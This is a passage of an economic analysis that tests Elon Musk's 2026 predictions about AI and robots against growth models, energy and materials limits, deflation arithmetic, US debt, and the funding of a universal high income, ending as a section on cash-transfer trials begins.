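In the first version, AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. Growth rises so slowly that it reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are just 13 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people still have to do some essential tasks. (No real economy could have infinite income. It means only that growth in the model keeps accelerating until the equations break down.)

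The slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) include a newer run of the fast version, in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. If we estimate the rates for the years between those Jones shows, the economy in 2036 is a little more than twice its present size. Output in these economists' most dramatic scenario is therefore about a fifth of what Musk expects.

In the same slides, Jones predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly". He gives self-driving cars as an example of the delay, since they took more than 20 years to get from a desert race in 2005 to where they are now. In his *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article, he accepts that AI will keep improving very quickly but still expects only a modest effect on total growth for a decade or two,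 according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

The best-known low forecast came from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, or under 1 percent in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7 percent in total. Acemoglu based his estimate on what early language models could do, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The economists who expect slow growth today mostly accept that AI is powerful but argue that other things, or "weak links", will hold it back. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists and AI company leaders to these weak links.

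Other economists and researchers take explosive growth more seriously. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the theory. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI released GATE, a model of how spending on computing power affects the share of tasks AI can do, and how that share affects output. In models of this kind, growth takes off once machines can do everything needed to make both goods and ideas. The same happens in Jones and Tonetti's model, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon machines will reach that point and whether there will still be essential tasks they can't do.

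Explosive growth may not require machines to do everything. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks fast enough. In effect, the bottlenecks shrink faster than they can slow the economy down.

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI research can keep accelerating only if doubling all the research done so far at least doubles what it delivers, both in how cheaply AI runs and in how much of the work it can do. If it delivers less, each round of progress contributes less than the next round requires. Cheaper AI allows more copies to work at once, much as a growing population supplies more scientists. But if AI gets cheaper without learning the remaining tasks, people again limit the pace of research.

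*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post Bayesian Investor wrote after a talk by Jones, argues that Jones expects automation too late and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The criticism is reasonable because one of Jones's two scenarios assumes that past trends continue, and AI has been improving faster than it did in the past. But even this forecast does not clearly imply Musk's tenfold increase in output by 2036. If growth rises from 3 percent now to 30 percent in 2040, output in 2036 would be between 2 and 3.5 times today's, depending on how early growth accelerates. A tenfold increase by then would require growth to average almost 30 percent a year, starting now.

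### Poverty, energy and materials

A few days after the Economist interview, the technology journalist Lance Ulanoff objected more bluntly. In TechRadar's *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream*, he argued that AI cannot change how people get goods and services, or "the fundamentals of resources and energy". He wrote that he sees homeless people in the streets of New York and that a seventh of the world lives in poverty. He compared the world to a carpet and AI to a vacuum cleaner that sucks up electricity and water.

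Musk's point about poverty is his best one, though it is more about who gets goods and services than how much machines can make. New York is one of the richest cities in the world and still has people sleeping on the street. World output is already about $12,000 a year per person, many times what it takes to escape extreme poverty, so more production does not automatically reach the people who need it. When Fink asked whether the gains from AI would be broad, Musk said they would, because AI companies will seek as many customers as they can. That is a good reason to expect cheap AI, but it is less reassuring for people with no income, because companies look for customers who can pay. To help those people, Musk has to rely on his plan for government payments.

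Ulanoff is right that energy supply is limited, but his carpet image exaggerates how much AI uses now. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, April 2026). Under governments' stated policies, the International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and AI facilities to account for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). The 2030 total would be roughly 3 percent of the electricity the world generates.

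Getting that power to the right place is harder. The agency says delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are limiting growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more than the grid can now support, and the agency does not expect them to build all of it.

An economy ten times as large would need much more electricity than its data centers alone. The agency's projection implies that data centers, which are among the fastest-growing users of power, will increase their use by about 16 percent a year. If electricity use grew in proportion to the economy, total use would have to rise by 26 percent a year. Actual growth could be lower, because machines get more efficient and many services need little energy. But abundance in Musk's sense means more houses, vehicles and food, which take a lot of energy to produce.

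The robots themselves would use only a small part of the energy needed. A billion robots drawing 500 watts each for 6,000 hours a year would use 3,000 terawatt-hours, about a tenth of the electricity the world generates now. Producing the steel, cement and fertilizer for the goods they make would take far more energy.

At Davos, Musk himself called electricity the limiting factor for AI, and at the G20 he predicted that AI chips would be short at least 15 gigawatts of power in 2027. Over a full year, that is about 130 terawatt-hours, more than a quarter of what all data centers used in 2025. He said chip production is rising by 40 to 50 percent a year, while available power outside China is rising by only 10 to 20 percent. These figures support much of Ulanoff's worry, at least for the next few years.

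Unlike Ulanoff, Musk thinks the limit is temporary, because the sun provides far more energy than people use. He told Fink that solar panels on an area of 100 by 100 miles could supply the whole United States. That would require about 20 watts per square meter of land, averaged over day and night. Real solar farms often produce less because they leave space between the rows, but even several times that area would be a small part of the country. The United States has enough sunlight and land but too few panels, batteries and power lines. Musk complained that American tariffs make solar power artificially expensive.

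He wants Tesla and SpaceX each to be able to make 100 gigawatts of solar panels a year, which he thought would take about three years. He divides panel capacity by four or five to account for nights and clouds, so the companies' combined 200 gigawatts of panels would provide 40 to 50 gigawatts of steady power. Each year's output would cover the power shortfall he predicted for AI chips three times over. Raising American electricity supply tenfold in ten years, however, would require adding 450 gigawatts of steady power a year, about ten times what the planned factories could provide.

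Musk also proposes putting data centers in orbit, where a solar panel produces about five times as much energy as on the ground because there is no night or weather. At Davos he said space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. This depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, becoming fully reusable, which he expects to cut the cost of reaching space by a factor of 100.

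Cooling a data center in orbit is possible but harder than he made it sound. Space is cold, but it has no air or water to carry heat away, so a data center can only radiate it. A flat radiator at room temperature sheds at most about 900 watts per square meter, counting both sides, so each gigawatt of computing would require building and launching more than a square kilometer of radiator.

If it works, orbital computing would address Ulanoff's complaint about AI's use of electricity and water, since data centers in space wouldn't take either from the places where people live. It would do much less for the rest of the economy. When Fink asked whether power from space could be sent back to Earth, Musk talked about using it in space for AI. Houses, food and cars would still need energy on the ground, and according to Musk, digital AI is the part that adds only 20 to 30 percent.

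Materials are a similar problem. A billion robots weighing 60 kilograms each would come to 60 million tonnes, about 3 percent of the steel the world makes in a year, so there is probably enough metal for the robots, but they would also need material to work with. *Elon Musk's version* (2026), a summary of the Economist interview that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio wrote with AI, lists steel, copper, transformers, permits and construction sites as limits alongside the chips and electricity that Musk usually names. Robots could eventually dig mines and build transformers faster than people do. But a new copper mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to first production, and much of that time goes into exploration, permits and financing, which extra robots would do little to speed up.

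## The prediction that prices will fall

Musk thinks prices would have to fall if machines multiplied output tenfold. In July he told Minton Beddoes that output growing faster than the money supply produces deflation, which he calls "just a statement of fact" on The Economist's recording. He went further on Nikhil Kamath's podcast in November 2025, where he said governments "simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as machines increase output (Pringle, *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*, 2025). He guessed that output would be growing faster than the money supply within three years, and that deflation and interest rates of zero might follow. The shift would then come by late 2028, well before the other changes he predicts.

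The "statement of fact" is nearly right, but whether money will grow more slowly than output depends on what governments and central banks do.

### The quantity equation

Economists write the connection between money and prices as

*MV* = *PY*

*M* is the money stock, meaning cash and bank deposits. *V* is velocity, the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar on newly produced goods and services. *P* is the price level and *Y* is real output. Suppose an island has $100 in coins, the islanders spend each coin five times a year, and they produce only 250 loaves of bread in that year. They spend $500, so a loaf costs $2. If they bake 500 loaves the next year, with the same coins and spending habits, a loaf costs $1.

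The equation is true by definition, because economists calculate *V* by dividing total spending by the money stock. To forecast prices with it, they have to assume something about *V*. Musk's "ratio of money to goods and services" is *M*/*Y*, which leaves out velocity and is proportional to the price level only if *V* stays constant.

For yearly changes, the equation becomes

1 + *π* = (1 + *m*)(1 + *v*) / (1 + *y*)

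where *π* is inflation and *m*, *v* and *y* are the growth rates of money, velocity and output. For tenfold growth in a decade, *y* is 25.9 percent. If money grows by 6 percent a year, roughly the American average in the two decades before the pandemic, and velocity doesn't change, then 1.06 / 1.259 = 0.842, and prices fall by about 16 percent a year. After ten years they are 82 percent lower, so a grocery shop that costs $100 today would cost $18.

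Slower growth gives very different results:

| Yearly growth of output | Yearly change in prices | Change over ten years | Money growth needed for 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +2.9% | +33% | 5.1% |
| 6% | none | none | 8.1% |
| 10% | −3.6% | −31% | 12.2% |
| 25.9% | −15.8% | −82% | 28.4% |

The middle two columns assume that money grows by 6 percent a year. At that rate, the extra 20 to 30 percent of output that Musk estimates AI could add over a decade without robots would not quite be enough to make prices fall. The deflation he predicts therefore depends on robots, which makes 2028 a strange date for it, since few are likely to be at work by then.

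In practice, velocity varies. In the United States it fell by about half between the late 1990s and the middle of 2020. In 2020 the money stock grew by about 25 percent but consumer prices rose by only 1.4 percent, largely because people and companies held on to much of the new money. Steep deflation would probably also reduce velocity, because if prices fell by 16 percent a year, a dollar held for a year would buy 19 percent more. If velocity fell by 5 percent a year as a result, prices would fall by 20 percent a year.

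### Central banks have a say

The last column of the table shows the main weakness in Musk's forecast. If the money stock grows by 28.4 percent a year and velocity holds steady, prices rise by 2 percent a year even with a tenfold rise in output. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, aims for 2 percent inflation, so it would treat a long fall in prices as a failure and try to stop it.

Musk's claim that money cannot grow fast enough is hard to reconcile with 2020, when it grew almost that fast for a year, or with his own remark to Minton Beddoes that a government can create money by changing a database. He could reply that officials would react too slowly. They would never have seen an economy grow at 26 percent, and a central banker might well hesitate to let the money stock multiply by 12 in a decade.

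The Fed doesn't set the money stock directly. Commercial banks create most money when they make loans, and the Fed influences lending mainly through interest rates. When prices fall, it can cut rates to about zero but not much further, because savers would rather hold cash than pay a bank to keep their money. Japan had this problem from the late 1990s. Its central bank kept rates near zero for most of the period to 2012, yet consumer prices fell by roughly 4 percent in total.

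Central banks can therefore miss their targets, though Japan missed by a small amount each year. A government could avoid relying on bank lending by sending newly created money directly to people. Musk recommends this, and if governments did it on a large enough scale, prices would not fall.

### Cheaper goods and dearer haircuts

Machines could make many things much cheaper without causing deflation. A household might spend $5,000 a month, $3,000 of it on things machines can make and $2,000 on rent and childcare. If the machine-made things halve in price and rent and childcare rise by 75 percent, the same purchases still cost $5,000.

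Between 2000 and 2020, the quality-adjusted price of televisions in the United States fell by more than 90 percent, while the price of hospital services more than doubled. Part of the explanation is Baumol's cost disease, an effect the American economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Suppose a potter in a factory makes ten mugs an hour, a barber gives one haircut an hour, and both earn $20 an hour. The labor in a mug costs $2 and the labor in a haircut costs $20. New machines then let the potter make 100 mugs an hour, and competition for workers raises factory pay to $40 an hour. The labor in a mug now costs 40 cents. The barber still gives one haircut an hour, but the salon has to pay him $40 as well or he will leave for the factory. The labor in a haircut now costs twice as much as before, even though cutting hair is no harder, and it costs as much as the labor in 100 mugs instead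 of ten.

The mechanism works only if factories compete with barbershops for workers. If robots make the mugs without any people, there is no reason for the barber's pay to rise, and it might fall as former potters learn to cut hair. On the other hand, people with a universal high income might refuse to cut hair all day unless the pay is very good. Once a robot can give a decent haircut, the price of haircuts will follow the same pattern as the price of mugs. Baumol's argument therefore applies better to a partly automated economy than to the one Musk expects in 2036.

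Land is a harder case for Musk because robots can't make more of it in the middle of a city. *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟* (席, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the Economist interview, lists homes, land in major cities, energy, good medical care, education and people's time among the things that will stay scarce. Giving everyone more money could simply push up the price of scarce assets. Energy and medical care may not stay scarce forever, since robots could build solar farms and perhaps treat patients. But a family that wants to live on a particular street near a particular school would still have to outbid other families, who would also be richer.

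A central bank that kept inflation at 2 percent would make this more visible. If machine-made goods fell in price by 16 percent in a year and made up 60 percent of spending, the price of everything else would have to rise by 29 percent for overall inflation to be 2 percent. Tenants' rents would rise sharply even though official inflation was low.

Even without such a policy, as goods get cheaper, further price cuts do less to lower the cost of living. If the household's machine-made purchases fall from $3,000 to $300 and its rent and childcare stay at $2,000, its monthly costs drop to $2,300. Halving the price of those goods would then save only $150, or 6.5 percent, because most of the household's spending would be on rent and childcare.

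### When falling prices do harm

Falling prices can be very bad for people who owe money, even if they sound like good news to anyone with savings and a secure income. A couple who earn $60,000 a year and have a $240,000 mortgage owe four years' income. If wages and prices both fall by 10 percent, they earn $54,000 but still owe $240,000, almost four and a half years' income. When many borrowers respond by spending less or selling their homes, prices can fall further, which makes debts even harder to repay. The American economist Irving Fisher called this process debt deflation in 1933.

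Deflation also gives people a reason to delay purchases. If prices fell by 16 percent a year, a $30,000 car would cost about $25,000 next year. People already buy phones and computers that they know will soon be cheaper, so a small yearly fall probably doesn't delay much spending, but a fall this large in the price of nearly everything might. Employers also find it hard to cut wages when prices fall, so some would cut jobs instead.

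In the worst American case, between 1929 and 1933, consumer prices fell by about a quarter, real output fell by about as much, and unemployment reached roughly 25 percent. Thousands of banks failed, the money stock (*M* in the quantity equation) shrank by about a third, and people spent money more slowly, which lowered *V*.

American prices also fell in the late nineteenth century, with much less damage. Between 1873 and 1896 consumer prices dropped by about 30 percent, or 1.6 percent a year, while real output more than doubled. Railroads and factories made production grow faster than the money supply, which the country tied to gold for most of the period. Total income in dollars still rose, so the average borrower did not fall behind. But severe depressions began in 1873 and 1893, and farmers with fixed mortgages and falling crop prices were so angry that the gold standard dominated the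 1896 presidential election.

The deflation Musk predicts would come from higher output, as much of the deflation did then. If money grew by 6 percent a year and velocity held steady, total income in dollars would also grow by 6 percent a year, even as prices fell. That growth makes a repeat of the 1930s less likely, but 6 percent is an average across all incomes. If robots took the couple's jobs, the extra dollars would go mostly to the robots' owners, and the couple would still owe $240,000.

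The predicted fall in prices would also be faster than any before it, at ten times the rate of 1873 to 1896 and more than twice the rate of 1929 to 1933. Deflation that fast might do harm even if its cause were beneficial.

### Whether AI and robots can solve the national debt

Musk also presents AI and robots as the answer to the US government's debt. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the businessman John Collison that without them the country is "1,000% going to go bankrupt" (Ma, *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*, 2026). He repeated the claim to his biographer Walter Isaacson in October, according to Stan's *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt* (2026). Musk had led the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, and concluded that the country would not get out of debt by cutting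 spending, because almost nobody in power really wants to.

The debt stood at $38.5 trillion in February, about 1.3 times what the country produces in a year. Interest cost $1.22 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Pringle. But "bankrupt" is too strong a word. The government borrows in a currency it controls, and the Fed can buy its bonds, so Ma considers an outright default less likely than for most borrowers. Inflation or painful spending cuts are more realistic dangers.

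Ma also points out that deflation would make the debt heavier in real terms. Growth pulls the other way by raising the income that the government can tax. The quantity equation helps to compare the two effects. Suppose the government adds nothing to the $38.5 trillion for ten years, which is very generous, and the economy starts at $30 trillion:

| Case | Output after ten years, in current dollars | Debt as a share of output |
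|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth of 3%, money grows 6% | $54 trillion | 72% |
| Tenfold growth, money grows 6%, prices fall 82% | $54 trillion | 72% |
| Tenfold growth, inflation held at 2% | $366 trillion | 11% |

The first two results are identical because debt is a fixed number of dollars and, with constant velocity, the economy's total dollar income grows exactly as fast as the money stock, however much the robots make. In the second case, output is ten times as large, but each dollar of debt is worth 5.6 times as much, so the debt ratio ends up the same as with ordinary growth and mild inflation. Robots could come close to solving the debt problem, but mainly if the Fed prevented the deflation that Musk predicts.

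The table leaves out interest. Musk expects rates to go to zero, which would eventually remove the interest bill as old bonds mature. But with prices falling by 16 percent a year, a bond that pays no interest still gives the lender a real return of about 19 percent, at taxpayers' expense. Rates also might not go to zero. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said in November 2026 that if AI raises productivity growth permanently, firms will want to borrow more to invest, which could push interest rates up even if inflation declines (Rugaber, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, 2026). Higher rates would reduce the gain in the table's last row, because the Treasury would have to replace old bonds with new ones that pay more interest.

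Musk could make a better argument, that an 82 percent fall in prices would allow the government to pay off its debt. It could buy the same vehicles, buildings and fuel for far fewer dollars, and if its revenue in dollars kept rising, it could run large surpluses. But Congress would have to save the money, which Musk says politicians won't do, rather than spend it on a universal high income. Social Security pensions, one of the largest items in the budget, don't go down when prices fall. The government also depends heavily on taxes on wages, so if robots replaced most workers, it would have to tax the robots' owners instead.

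For now, AI may be making the debt slightly more expensive. AI developers are borrowing heavily to build data centers, and they compete with the government for lenders. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September list this competition among the reasons market commentators gave for higher interest rates on Treasury bonds.

### What AI has done to prices so far

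Musk has warned of deflation before. *Elon Musk has gone from worrying about inflation* (Prakash, 2022) reports that he tweeted in September 2022 that a major increase in the Fed's interest rate "risks deflation", five months after he told analysts that inflation was worse than reported. The Fed made a large increase that month and several more afterward. Inflation fell from about 8 percent to 3 percent by the middle of 2023, so prices were still rising, but more slowly. This is weak evidence about his AI argument, because he was then worried about weak demand rather than abundant supply, but it is a reason for caution about his timing.

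Prices are still rising faster than the Fed wants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026) reports a rise equivalent to about 4.1 percent a year, twice the Fed's target. Prices rose by 3.7 percent in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). There is no yearly figure for October 2026 because a government shutdown prevented officials from collecting prices in October 2025, according to CBS News' *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows* (2026). Inflation was about 3 percent when Musk made his three-year forecast, so in the first year it moved away from his prediction.

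AI is one of the causes. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to invest $720 billion in 2026, mostly in data centers, according to Rugaber's *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (2026), an Associated Press report from July. Chip factories could not keep up with demand, and JPMorgan Chase estimated that some memory chips would cost up to 400 percent more by the end of 2026 than in 2024. Prices also rose for consumer electronics, the usual example of goods that technology makes cheaper. Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25 percent and said it had "never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly". In October smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record.

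Data centers also raise electricity prices, both by using power and by making utilities pay for new capacity. Electricity cost 5.9 percent more in May 2026 than a year earlier, and its price rose 0.9 percent in October alone, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. October CPI Beats Forecasts as Electricity Prices Rise 0.9%* (2026). Goldman Sachs expected increases of 6 percent in both 2026 and 2027 and 3 percent in 2028, when Musk thinks general deflation may begin.

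But AI explains only part of the inflation. Many economists expected it to add roughly half a percentage point to core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, by the end of 2026. The war with Iran raised fuel prices, and tariffs had made imports more expensive. Without AI, inflation would probably still be above 2 percent.

Fed officials disagree mainly about how long the effect will last. Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in May 2026, has argued that AI will make the economy more efficient, letting it grow faster with less inflation. He admitted in July that AI investment was increasing demand, and in October he called AI a "shock" and said the path might be "very bumpy", according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). When he spoke about AI and growth in November, he did not mention inflation.

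Several of his colleagues are more worried. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in July that the central bank should not ignore AI's effect on prices if demand keeps exceeding supply. *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* (Almazora, 2026) reported that by October officials increasingly saw the investment boom as a lasting source of inflation. In November, Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, called inflation "borderline disturbingly high" and said AI investment could help overheat the economy (CBS News, *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says*, 2026).

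The Fed raised interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point in September and left them unchanged in October, according to Cameron's *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (2026). ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026) reported that the minutes of the October meeting pointed to further increases, partly because of AI. Higher rates may do little to slow companies that expect enormous profits from AI. The headline of Lichtenberg's *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (2026) describes a boom the Fed "can't cool" and predicts that ordinary businesses and households will pay for the Fed's attempt to cool it.

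Economists who expect AI to hold prices down mostly predict disinflation, in which prices still rise but more slowly. Rick Rieder of BlackRock wrote in August 2025 of "disinflationary growth", in which costs fall and output rises, and Pringle found that this milder view was the usual one. Investors seem to agree. In September 2026 the Fed's measures of long-term inflation expectations were still consistent with its 2 percent target. They would not have been if many people expected prices to fall by 16 percent a year.

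None of this refutes Musk's long-run argument. Companies pay for chips, copper and construction workers years before a data center produces anything useful, so demand rises before supply does. The columnist Jonathan Levin makes a similar point about Warsh in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (2026), calling AI disinflation a long-run bet at a time when AI is clearly adding to inflation. This delay is a bigger problem for Musk, because he allows only ten years. Companies would have to build a billion robots, and the mines, factories and power plants they need, before those robots could supply the world with cheap goods. That would be a much larger investment boom than the present one, and it could keep prices rising for much of the decade.

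## The prediction that governments will send everyone money

If machines do most of the work, people without wages will need another way to get a share of what the machines make. Musk wants governments to send them money. In an April 2026 post, he called "Universal high income via checks issued by the Federal government" the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI (quoted in Widerquist, *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*). In June he wrote that it would be "better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury". *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026) notes that he gave no funding mechanism or timeline.

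He repeated the idea on September 29, beside President Trump outside the White House. According to *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said everyone in the world could have better medical care than he has now. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called out, and Musk replied that jobs have always changed. The reporter had a point, since about half of Americans get their health insurance through an employer.

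These statements are recommendations more than forecasts. Musk says governments *should* send checks, but he gives little reason to think they will. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) summarizes a reason offered by the futurist Martin Ford, who argues that if people no longer get spending money from jobs, they will need another source of it or companies will run out of customers. Business as a whole therefore has an interest in the payments, but each company would rather have somebody else pay for them. The owners of robots could also do quite well by making things for one another.

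Widerquist, a philosopher who has argued for a basic income for decades, considers universal high income little more than a new name for it. He takes "basic" to mean a floor under whatever else people earn, however high. On that reading, the practical question is how much a government can afford. Musk has not named an amount, so this section uses $60,000 a year per person, roughly what the median full-time American worker earns. Paying that to 340 million people would cost $20.4 trillion a year, about two thirds of US GDP. Paying only adults would cost about $16 trillion.

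### Paying with new money

A government can fund the checks with taxes or with newly created money. It can also borrow, but then it has to repay the loan later. Musk's prediction relies on new money, which he expects to do no more than offset falling prices.

The quantity equation gives a rough limit on how much new money governments could send people. To keep inflation at 2 percent, the money stock can grow by 5.1 percent a year if output grows at an ordinary 3 percent, and by 28.4 percent a year if output grows tenfold over a decade. If the money stock is $22 trillion, the new money in the first year comes to about $3,300 per person in the ordinary case and $18,400 in Musk's.

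Neither is close to $60,000. To pay that much, the government would have to nearly double the money stock in a year. Prices would then rise by about 87 percent with ordinary growth, and by 53 percent even if tenfold growth had already begun.

The government also can't count on getting all the new money, because banks create most of it when they lend. The money that the Federal Reserve issues, as cash and banks' deposits with it, equals only about a quarter of the money stock. To get the rest, the government would have to stop banks from expanding their lending. Irving Fisher supported a similar plan in the 1930s, but it would be awkward during a boom in which companies need loans to build robots and power plants.

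The outlook for Musk's plan improves a lot with time, because a growing economy needs more new money every year. The table shows the yearly payment per person in first-year prices, with inflation at 2 percent and a constant population:

| Case | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% growth, all new money | $3,300 | $3,700 | $4,300 |
| 3% growth, a quarter of new money | $800 | $900 | $1,100 |
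| Tenfold growth, all new money | $18,400 | $46,200 | $146,000 |
| Tenfold growth, a quarter of new money | $4,600 | $11,500 | $36,500 |

If output grew tenfold and the government received all the new money, the payment would pass $60,000 in the seventh year. So if Musk is right about output, new money could eventually pay for a high income, though it would take most of the decade.

But the payment depends on how fast the economy is growing as well as how rich it is. Suppose output grows tenfold by 2036 and growth then settles back to 3 percent. The country is still as rich, but it needs much less new money each year, so the most the government can pay without raising inflation falls from $146,000 to about $33,000. People who had planned around the larger payment would be angry.

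The prediction also faces institutional problems. Under current law, the Treasury cannot create money. It spends from an account at the Fed that it fills with taxes and borrowing. Congress would have to authorize the payments, and the Fed would have to create the money by buying government bonds. When people deposited their checks, their banks would have larger balances at the Fed, which pays interest on them. At today's interest rates, the new money would cost the government something, much as borrowing does.

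The nearest precedent is the pandemic payments of 2020 and 2021, when the Treasury sent most American adults three checks of up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400, about $800 billion in all. It borrowed the money while the Fed was buying huge amounts of government bonds. Inflation reached 9 percent in June 2022. Broken supply chains and the war in Ukraine explain part of that, and economists still disagree about how much. Musk could fairly reply that output was not booming then, whereas he expects robots to make it boom, but the checks also came to only $3,200 per adult at most over a year.

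Widerquist calls Musk's prediction about inflation possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". He argues that governments can't rely on it to fund payments year after year, and that at some point they will need taxes to stop wealthier people from spending so much that prices rise. His caution seems right, because if growth fell short for two or three years, a government that had promised $60,000 would have to reduce the payments, accept high inflation or raise taxes.

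### Paying with taxes

Musk may be willing to pay "trillions in tax", as The Economist put it, but his own fortune could not fund payments to everyone for long. He was worth more than $1.1 trillion on the day SpaceX went public, according to *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being* (Rogelberg, 2026). Divided among 340 million people, that is about $3,200 each, or 20 days of a $60,000 annual income. The government could take it only once, and selling that many shares would push down their price.

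A permanent high income requires a lasting source of revenue. At today's output, the payments would take 68 percent of everything the United States produces, on top of the quarter or so that its governments already collect. If output doubled, the share would fall to 34 percent, but total taxes would still be higher than in any rich country now. If output grew to ten times its current level, the share would be only 7 percent, less than the United States currently spends on Social Security and Medicare. Taxes would then be an easier way to fund the payments than creating new money, because the revenue would continue when growth slowed.

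(Whether people would consider $60,000 a high income in that economy is another matter. Output per person would be about $880,000.)

Some estimates of the cost of a basic income are far lower. Widerquist and Jack Rossbach calculated that a payment just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67 percent of GDP, down from over 9 percent half a century ago. This must be a net cost, because sending everyone a poverty-level income would take several times as much. If a nurse receives $15,000 and pays $15,000 more in tax, the net cost of including her is zero. The method is sensible for today's economy, in which most adults earn something. It gives less support to Musk's prediction, because if hardly anyone has wages, hardly anyone can return the payment through taxes, and the net cost approaches the full cost.

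Most of the tax burden would then fall on the owners of the machines. The richest 10% of American households own roughly 90% of the stock market, and the savings from AI are expected to reach company profits and share prices before they reach wages, if they ever do. A government that now depends on taxing wages would have to tax profits, capital gains, land or spending instead.

Americans owe capital gains tax only when they sell an asset. A founder whose shares rise from $1 million to $100 million can keep them, borrow against them to live on, and leave them to heirs who owe no income tax on the gain. Musk described his wealth to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis as "some percentage ownership in companies that I built", which is the kind of wealth that mostly escapes income tax. A tax on spending is harder to avoid, but the people who live on the government's checks would pay part of it,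 so the checks would have to be larger.

Owners can also try to avoid taxes by moving their profits or themselves abroad. A company can assign its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have the American business pay to use it, which shifts the profit abroad. The computers can be abroad too, since a data center in Norway can serve users in Ohio. Robots are easier to tax because they have to be where the work is done. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large companies, which would limit how far countries can compete by offering low taxes, but the United States has not adopted it. Americans would find it harder to escape taxes by moving themselves, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live and charges wealthy people an exit tax if they renounce citizenship.

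Ioana Marinescu, who doubted Musk's dates for automation, has studied basic income as a response to lost jobs. She told Rogelberg she worries that those who benefit from AI may ask afterward why they should pay for everyone else's problems. She added that "we don't yet know exactly who wins, who loses". That uncertainty is a good argument for writing the rules early, because a software engineer who might be either rich or unemployed in 2032 has a reason to support a tax now as insurance. By 2032, the winners will know who they are and will have more money to spend on lobbying.

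### Countries without AI companies or robots

Musk told the reporters at the White House that everyone in the world could have excellent medical care. But his plan for checks depends on a national treasury, and most countries have no large AI companies to tax.

A country of 50 million people that produces $2,000 worth of goods and services per person a year has a total output of $100 billion. Giving everyone an income of $60,000 would cost $3 trillion a year, 30 times that output. Creating more of its own currency would not help much if the country imports its robots and AI services, because it has to pay for them in dollars or yuan, and the new money would mostly reduce what its currency buys abroad. Musk's argument about inflation holds only where output grows along with the money supply.

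Poor countries could even lose income. Many have grown by selling cheap labor to the rest of the world, in clothing factories or call centers, and robots and AI would compete with those workers. But AI services might become so cheap that a village clinic could afford a very good medical adviser, which would help people even if no government sent them money. Robots would take longer to spread because, at $30,000, one costs 15 years of the average person's income in the country just described.

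A government can try to tax foreign companies on what they sell to its residents. Britain charges large digital companies 2 percent of their British revenue. But Canada dropped a similar tax in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and a poorer country would have less bargaining power than Canada.

The remaining option is for rich countries to pay. Giving $1,000 a year to everyone outside the United States would cost the country almost $8 trillion a year, about a quarter of its output. Rich countries gave roughly a third of one percent of their income as foreign aid in 2024, and cut it afterward. They could afford far more if the economy grew tenfold, but they already give less than they can afford. Musk has not proposed any transfer between countries, and his Department of Government Efficiency helped to close the main American aid agency in 2025.

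### What cash trials have found

Several large trials have tested what people do with regular payments. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund, ran the best-known American one from 2020 to 2023. It recruited 3,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois and randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 served as a comparison group and got $50 a month.

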